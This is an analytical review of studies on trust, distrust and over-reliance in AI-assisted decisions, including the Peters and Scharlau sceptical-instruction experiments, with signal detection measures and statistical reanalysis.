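In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi and colleagues argued that distrust is warranted when a system is untrustworthy and people distrust it for that reason. Peters and Visser recommended some distrust of good systems too, because even the best models make errors. In their view, users need enough trust to use a system and "a healthy amount of distrust" towards its output. Someone with healthy distrust is critical of individual answers but still willing to use the system.

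Most researchers who worry about over-reliance aim instead for calibrated trust, which they often call "appropriate trust". Peters and Visser find this ambiguous, because a user who should not trust an answer could either lack trust in it or actively distrust it. Researchers rarely measure the difference. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) cites a review by Mehrotra and co-authors in which 75% of articles on appropriate trust did not define it and only 14% of studies considered distrust.

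Peters and Visser imagine a tool that helps chatbot users spot false statements. It might lower trust, because users would see more errors. It might also leave trust unchanged, or even raise it, because people who can check a chatbot may feel safer using it. A researcher who measured only trust could conclude that the tool had failed. This is a good argument for measuring something besides trust, though not necessarily distrust. Counting how many false statements users catch would test the tool more directly.

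### Distrust of a system that works

Peters and Visser justify distrust by the errors that systems make. Paaßen and colleagues argue that people can have good reason to distrust even a system that makes no errors. Their example is a health insurer that would profit from high risk scores, whether or not it inflates them. They describe healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting. Such distrust concerns who is using the system and why, whereas Peters and Visser's version mostly concerns the system's answers.

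Paaßen and colleagues borrow Luhmann's distinction between risk, which comes from a person's own decisions, and danger, which comes from outside. A sailor who chose to cross the Atlantic in the 16th century took the risk of meeting pirates, but for an enslaved person on the same ship, pirates were a danger. Similarly, the insurer takes a risk when it relies on the scores, while the customer faces a danger because she had no say. Luhmann connected trust only with risk, so on his view it makes little sense to ask the customer to trust the system. She can still be critical of the company that uses it.

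Her distrust can't prevent over-reliance in the usual sense, because she receives no advice to reject. She could complain, change insurers or campaign for regulation. Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that many people have no such options, for example when an employer's rules require them to follow a system's results. People also need some basis for their distrust. Doctors can doubt a program's diagnosis because they trust their own experience, but people without that experience may have nothing to compare the diagnosis with. People for whom a system works well may never notice that it works badly for others, as some face recognition software does for people with darker skin.

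One objection is that distrust delays useful systems. Paaßen and colleagues ask how long an institution should wait for everyone to get over their distrust. They answer that the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft involving AI justifies some delay, during which people can learn about a proposed use and decide whether they want it. This seems right for the insurer's scores but is less convincing for a program that detects cancer, because patients would miss its benefits during the delay.

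### Users who always know when to distrust

If healthy distrust worked perfectly, people would follow all of a system's correct advice and none of its incorrect advice. But Peters points out in his dissertation that users who could do this would already know the answers, so they would need the system at most as a convenience, as a mathematician uses a calculator. They would also face no uncertainty, which both trust and distrust require.

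In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) suggest a more modest aim. Users need only a sense of when errors are likely, and a vague unease may be enough. A doctor who knows that mammography works poorly on dense breasts has reason to doubt a program that reports cancer in a mammogram of them, even though she doesn't know whether the patient has cancer.

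The problem is also smaller when an answer is easier to check than to find. The paralegal might need a minute to look up a reference that would have taken her an hour to discover, so she can catch every false reference and still save a lot of time. When checking means doing the whole task again, as in judging whether a photograph is fake, the chatbot would save much less time.

In tasks like that, a vague unease has to be quite accurate to be useful, and the better the system is, the more accurate it has to be. Suppose there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting the advice means choosing the other one. If the advice is right 90% of the time, correct advice is nine times as common as incorrect advice. A user who rejects whatever makes her uneasy will then do better than someone who follows everything only if incorrect advice makes her uneasy more than nine times as often as correct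 advice does. If the advice is right 80% of the time, the ratio has to be more than four, and at 60% it has to be more than one and a half.

### A sceptical instruction

Peters and Scharlau tested whether telling people to be sceptical helps them use AI advice. Their 131 participants sorted 216 images into two categories without help, then did so again one to ten days later with advice they believed came from an AI. In two of the four experiments, the images were real photographs and AI-generated fakes. In the other two, they were abstract shapes that belonged to "Type A" or "Type B" depending on their colour, their proportions and the curve of one side. The researchers ran each version once in a laboratory (61 students in total) and once online (70 people in total). The best performers won a bonus, €40 in the laboratory, so participants had a stake in the outcome, though a far smaller one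 than patients have in a medical diagnosis.

The advice did not really come from an AI. The researchers set its chance of being correct at 90% for the first 72 images. Over the next 72 they lowered it to 75%, then 60%, then 45%, and for the last 72 they returned it to 90%.

All participants learned that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. The neutral instruction told them to use its advice. The sceptical instruction added that some errors might be obvious to humans, and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest. It told participants to use the advice cautiously and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

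### How signal detection theory measures reliance

Counting correct answers can be misleading, because someone who calls every image fake will catch all the fakes even if they can't tell fake images from real ones. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two categories apart, called sensitivity or d′ ("d-prime"), from a bias towards one answer.

Suppose a "hit" means calling a fake image fake, and a "false alarm" means calling a real image fake. If *h* is the share of fakes that a person calls fake and *f* is the share of real images that she calls fake, the model assumes that

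*h* = Φ(d′/2 − *c*)

*f* = Φ(−d′/2 − *c*)

Here *c* is the bias, and it is positive for someone reluctant to call images fake. The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Solving the two equations for d′ gives

d′ = Φ⁻¹(*h*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. For example, someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 1 − (−1), or 2, and no bias. A more reluctant person might have 69% hits and only 7% false alarms. Her d′ is 0.5 − (−1.5), which is also 2, but her bias is 0.5. The two are equally good at telling fakes from real images. Someone who guesses at random has a d′ of 0.

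For each participant, Peters and Scharlau subtracted d′ without advice from d′ with advice, first for all the images together and then separately for those with correct and incorrect advice. Correct advice will raise d′ both for people who follow all advice and for people who rely on it appropriately. Incorrect advice will lower d′ for people who follow all advice, but will hardly change it for those who rely on advice appropriately.

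### What the instruction changed

Advice helped. Average d′ was 0.95 without it and 1.83 with it. But the sceptical instruction did not increase the benefit:

| Change in d′ with advice | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Correct advice | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Incorrect advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The two groups differed little overall, and their intervals overlapped. When the advice was correct, the sceptical group gained about 0.13 less than the neutral group, and the 95% interval for this difference excluded zero. When the advice was incorrect, the sceptical group lost slightly less, but the interval for this difference included zero. The instruction therefore reduced the gains from good advice more than it reduced the losses from bad advice. It seemed to help in only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes. It made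 no difference in the online version with photographs, and results were slightly worse with it in the other two.

The participants' decisions show much the same thing. Peters and Scharlau report how often each group gave the answer that the advice recommended:

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Accepted incorrect advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |

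A Bayesian comparison favoured no difference in overall acceptance by about 14 to 1. Even if the small differences in the table were real, the instruction would not have helped overall. It reduced acceptance of incorrect advice by 1.8 percentage points and of correct advice by only 0.7, but correct advice was about four times as common. Over 216 images, this means accepting about 0.8 fewer incorrect pieces of advice and rejecting about 1.3 more correct ones. At these rates, the instruction would have helped only if the advice had been right less than about 71% of the time.

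The published counts also show how accurate people's doubts were. Across both groups, participants were right about 66% of the time without advice and 79.3% of the time with it, and they would have been right 79.7% of the time if they had followed all of it. They rejected incorrect advice 3.8 times as often as correct advice, so their doubts were informative. But because the advice was right so often, they would have needed a ratio above 3.9 to do better than by following all of it, so it is unsurprising that encouraging them to act on their doubts did not help.

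The experiments are weaker evidence about distrust itself, because the instruction may not have produced any. On a scale from 1 to 7, the sceptical group reported only about 0.16 points more distrust and 0.17 points less trust than the neutral group, and both intervals included zero. Participants had at least taken in the instruction, since those in the laboratory both read and heard it and those online had to summarise it. Peters suggests that participants' experience of the advice may have influenced them more than anything they read beforehand. The neutral group had also heard that the AI could make errors, so the two groups started with similar information.

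Participants also could not check the advice except by judging the image again, and their judgement was usually worse than the advice. The paralegal is in a much better position because she can look up a reference in a database. A sceptical instruction might help her more, provided it led her to check more references and not simply to use fewer.

### After the advice got worse

Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the session with advice. The ratings hardly changed when the advice fell to 75% correct. By the end of the bad phase, trust had fallen and distrust had risen, and neither recovered after the advice returned to 90%. The paper's abstract wrongly reverses the direction of these changes, but its results section and Peters's dissertation both report them as described here.

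In both groups, performance (d′) fell from about 2.0 before the bad phase to 1.3 or 1.4 during it, then returned to about 2.0. Participants' ratings of how much they used the advice also returned to their earlier level, even though they had become more distrustful. Relying on the advice again was sensible, since it was again much more accurate than they were on their own.

Peters and Scharlau expected the bad phase to teach people to reject incorrect advice and so raise d′, but d′ was no higher at the end than at the start. One reason may be that people learn from a run of errors that the system can fail, but not how to recognise its failures.

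These ratings do not help decide whether the two attitudes belong on one scale or two. Trust and distrust moved in opposite directions, as they would on a single scale. But the researchers used only one question for each, and they acknowledge that some participants may have answered the distrust question by reversing their answer about trust.

### Looking for distrust in visual attention

A user may be uneasy about an answer but be unable to report this on a questionnaire. In *Assessing visual attention when distrusting AI decisions*, Peters defined healthy distrust as a temporary state of increased attention and vigilance towards a decision that may be wrong. If that is right, incorrect advice might change what people attend to, even when they don't report distrusting it.

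Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau tested this with 51 students but excluded two who were guessing in part of the task. Participants saw two shapes and one label, "A" or "B", which could be correct for both shapes, one or neither. They knew that the labels did not come from an AI but had to imagine that they did. Both shapes flickered, either at the same moment or up to a tenth of a second apart. Participants reported which had flickered first, then judged whether the label was correct for each shape.

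The researchers used a model in which a person has a total processing capacity *C* and divides it between the two shapes. If one shape gets a share *w*, the person processes it at speed *v*₁ = *Cw* and the other at speed *v*₂ = *C*(1 − *w*). When the first shape flickers *t* seconds before the second, the probability that the person reports it as first is

1 − e^(−*v*₁*t*) + e^(−*v*₁*t*) × *v*₁/(*v*₁ + *v*₂)

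The part before the plus sign is the chance that she registers the first flicker before the second one happens. If she does not, the two flickers compete, and she is more likely to register the faster one first. People who judge the order more accurately have a higher *C*, and people who tend to report one shape as first give it a larger *w*.

If incorrect labels attracted attention, the share for wrongly labelled shapes should have been above 0.5, but it was 0.50, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.51. Total capacity was 112 flickers a second when both labels were correct and 106 when both were wrong. The abstract presents this reduction as a finding, but the interval for the difference runs from −2.1 to 14, which includes zero. A difference of that size would also have little effect. If one shape flickered 17 milliseconds before the other, the model predicts people would get the order right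 80.3% of the time with the higher capacity and 79.3% with the lower.

The drop in capacity was also unrelated to how well participants judged the labels (r = .04). Attention did depend on how difficult the shapes were to categorise. The researchers expected the harder shape to get more attention, but in an earlier experiment with 32 students, participants gave about 55% of their attention to the easier shape and 45% to the harder one. Time pressure may have led them to concentrate on the shapes they had a good chance of getting right.

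Peters and colleagues also let participants postpone some judgements and see the shapes again later. This resembles a recommendation by the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who thinks people should pause before accepting or rejecting information because distrust can also make them disbelieve things that are true. Only 12 participants postponed a judgement, so the researchers could not tell whether doing so helped.

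The researchers conclude that neither measure of attention clearly indicates healthy distrust. Even a clear result would have been weak evidence of a link between attention and distrust, because they left participants' six ratings of trust and distrust out of the analysis. It would have shown only that people attend differently to incorrect labels, which they might do without distrusting the system that produced them.

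### Disclaimers and disclosed limitations

Many chatbots display a notice that their answers may contain mistakes and that users should check them. Peters and Scharlau compare such disclaimers to their sceptical instruction and describe two experiments from 2024 with different results. Metzger and colleagues showed people a disclaimer about a chatbot's limitations before they used it, and found no change in attitudes towards its output. Bo and colleagues displayed a disclaimer while people used a language model, and found less over-reliance.

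Peters and Scharlau suggest that a continuous disclaimer may work better than one that people see only at the start. This is plausible because people can easily forget a warning after a few questions. But the outcomes they describe also differ, since one concerns attitudes and the other reliance. To find out whether timing matters, researchers would have to vary it within one experiment and measure the same outcome for both disclaimers.

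Even a continuous disclaimer is the same for correct and incorrect answers, so users can't use it to decide which ones to doubt. It could help the paralegal by reminding her to look up references, but someone with no practical way to check may just accept fewer answers of both kinds. Peters suggests testing repeated warnings, with some appearing at random and others just before an error. Warnings before errors would probably work better, but they raise a version of the problem with the all-knowing user, because a developer who could predict errors that well might be able to prevent many of them.

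Developers can also describe a system's weaknesses in more detail. Peters and Visser cite de Visser and co-authors, who recommend reducing excessive trust by showing people examples of a system's failures or telling them about its limitations. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested something similar with 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with a program's melanoma score, a second score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction.

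Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. One contained no examples, and three showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. For every image, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. The researchers calculated how far these ratings were from several measures of the program's actual performance.

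Whether people had seen confident or unconfident predictions made no difference. Those who learned about the effects of small distortions rated individual predictions differently from those who saw no examples, but Ventura and colleagues describe the differences as inconsistent. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for factors such as participants' general tendency to trust AI. Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 images, perhaps because participants never found out which predictions were correct.

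Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of images, and the program performed better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, and the introduction explained another 3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience. Suppose everyone rated every prediction at 70%. If the program was right 60% of the time in one set and 80% in another, ratings would be 10 points too high in the first and 10 points too low in the second. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed any difference in the program's performance. For the trust ratings themselves, the set explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction about 5%.

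The study also collected ratings but didn't measure reliance, so it can't show whether people who know a program's limitations are better at rejecting its mistakes. The three ratings for each image were almost interchangeable (correlations between .87 and .93), so participants may have been reporting only how likely they thought each prediction was to be correct.

### Whether distrust predicts reliance beyond trust

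Peters and Scharlau's data allow a rough test of whether distrust ratings help to predict reliance once trust is known, because they correlated trust and distrust separately with what the 131 participants did:

| | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting advice | .37 | −.26 |
| Switching from one's own earlier answer to the advice | .43 | −.25 |
| Change in d′ with correct advice | .38 | −.26 |
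| Change in d′ with incorrect advice | −.39 | .32 |

Participants who were more distrustful gained less from correct advice and lost less from incorrect advice. We would expect this if they relied less on all advice, so it does not show that they were better at choosing which advice to reject.

Distrust also seems to have added little to what trust already predicted. A partial correlation estimates how closely distrust goes with acceptance among people with equal trust. If *r* is the correlation between trust and distrust, it is

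(−.26 − .37*r*) / √((1 − .37²)(1 − *r*²))

The partial correlation is almost exactly zero when *r*, the correlation between trust and distrust, is −.70. Peters and Scharlau describe *r* as strongly negative. If *r* were −.5, the partial correlation would be about −.09, and if *r* were −.8, it would be about .06. None of these values would be statistically significant, since with 131 people a partial correlation has to be around .17 in either direction. The estimate is rough because the study measured each attitude with only one question, and a noisy measure of distrust could hide a small separate effect.

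McGrath and colleagues' distrust items likewise did not improve predictions of whether people intended to use a system. But distrust may affect checking more than acceptance. Peters and Visser note that Benamati and colleagues suggested this after studying online banking. For example, a paralegal who looks up a reference and finds it genuine will accept it, just like a colleague who never looked.

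Trust does not predict reliance very well either. A correlation of .37 means that trust accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much advice people accepted. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system, and a finding that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Peters and Scharlau's counts suggest something similar. Participants accepted incorrect advice 67% of the time when it matched their answer from the first session, and 35% of the time when it contradicted that answer. Some of this gap reflects people making the same mistake twice, but it also means that a user's doubts are least likely to stop her from accepting wrong advice when the system makes the same mistake she does.

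Expertise may matter more than trust or distrust, because people need some knowledge to find an error once they suspect one. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals who used AI for work tasks. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often handed the task over, copied the result and checked it only superficially. However, ways of working that preserved people's own understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished.
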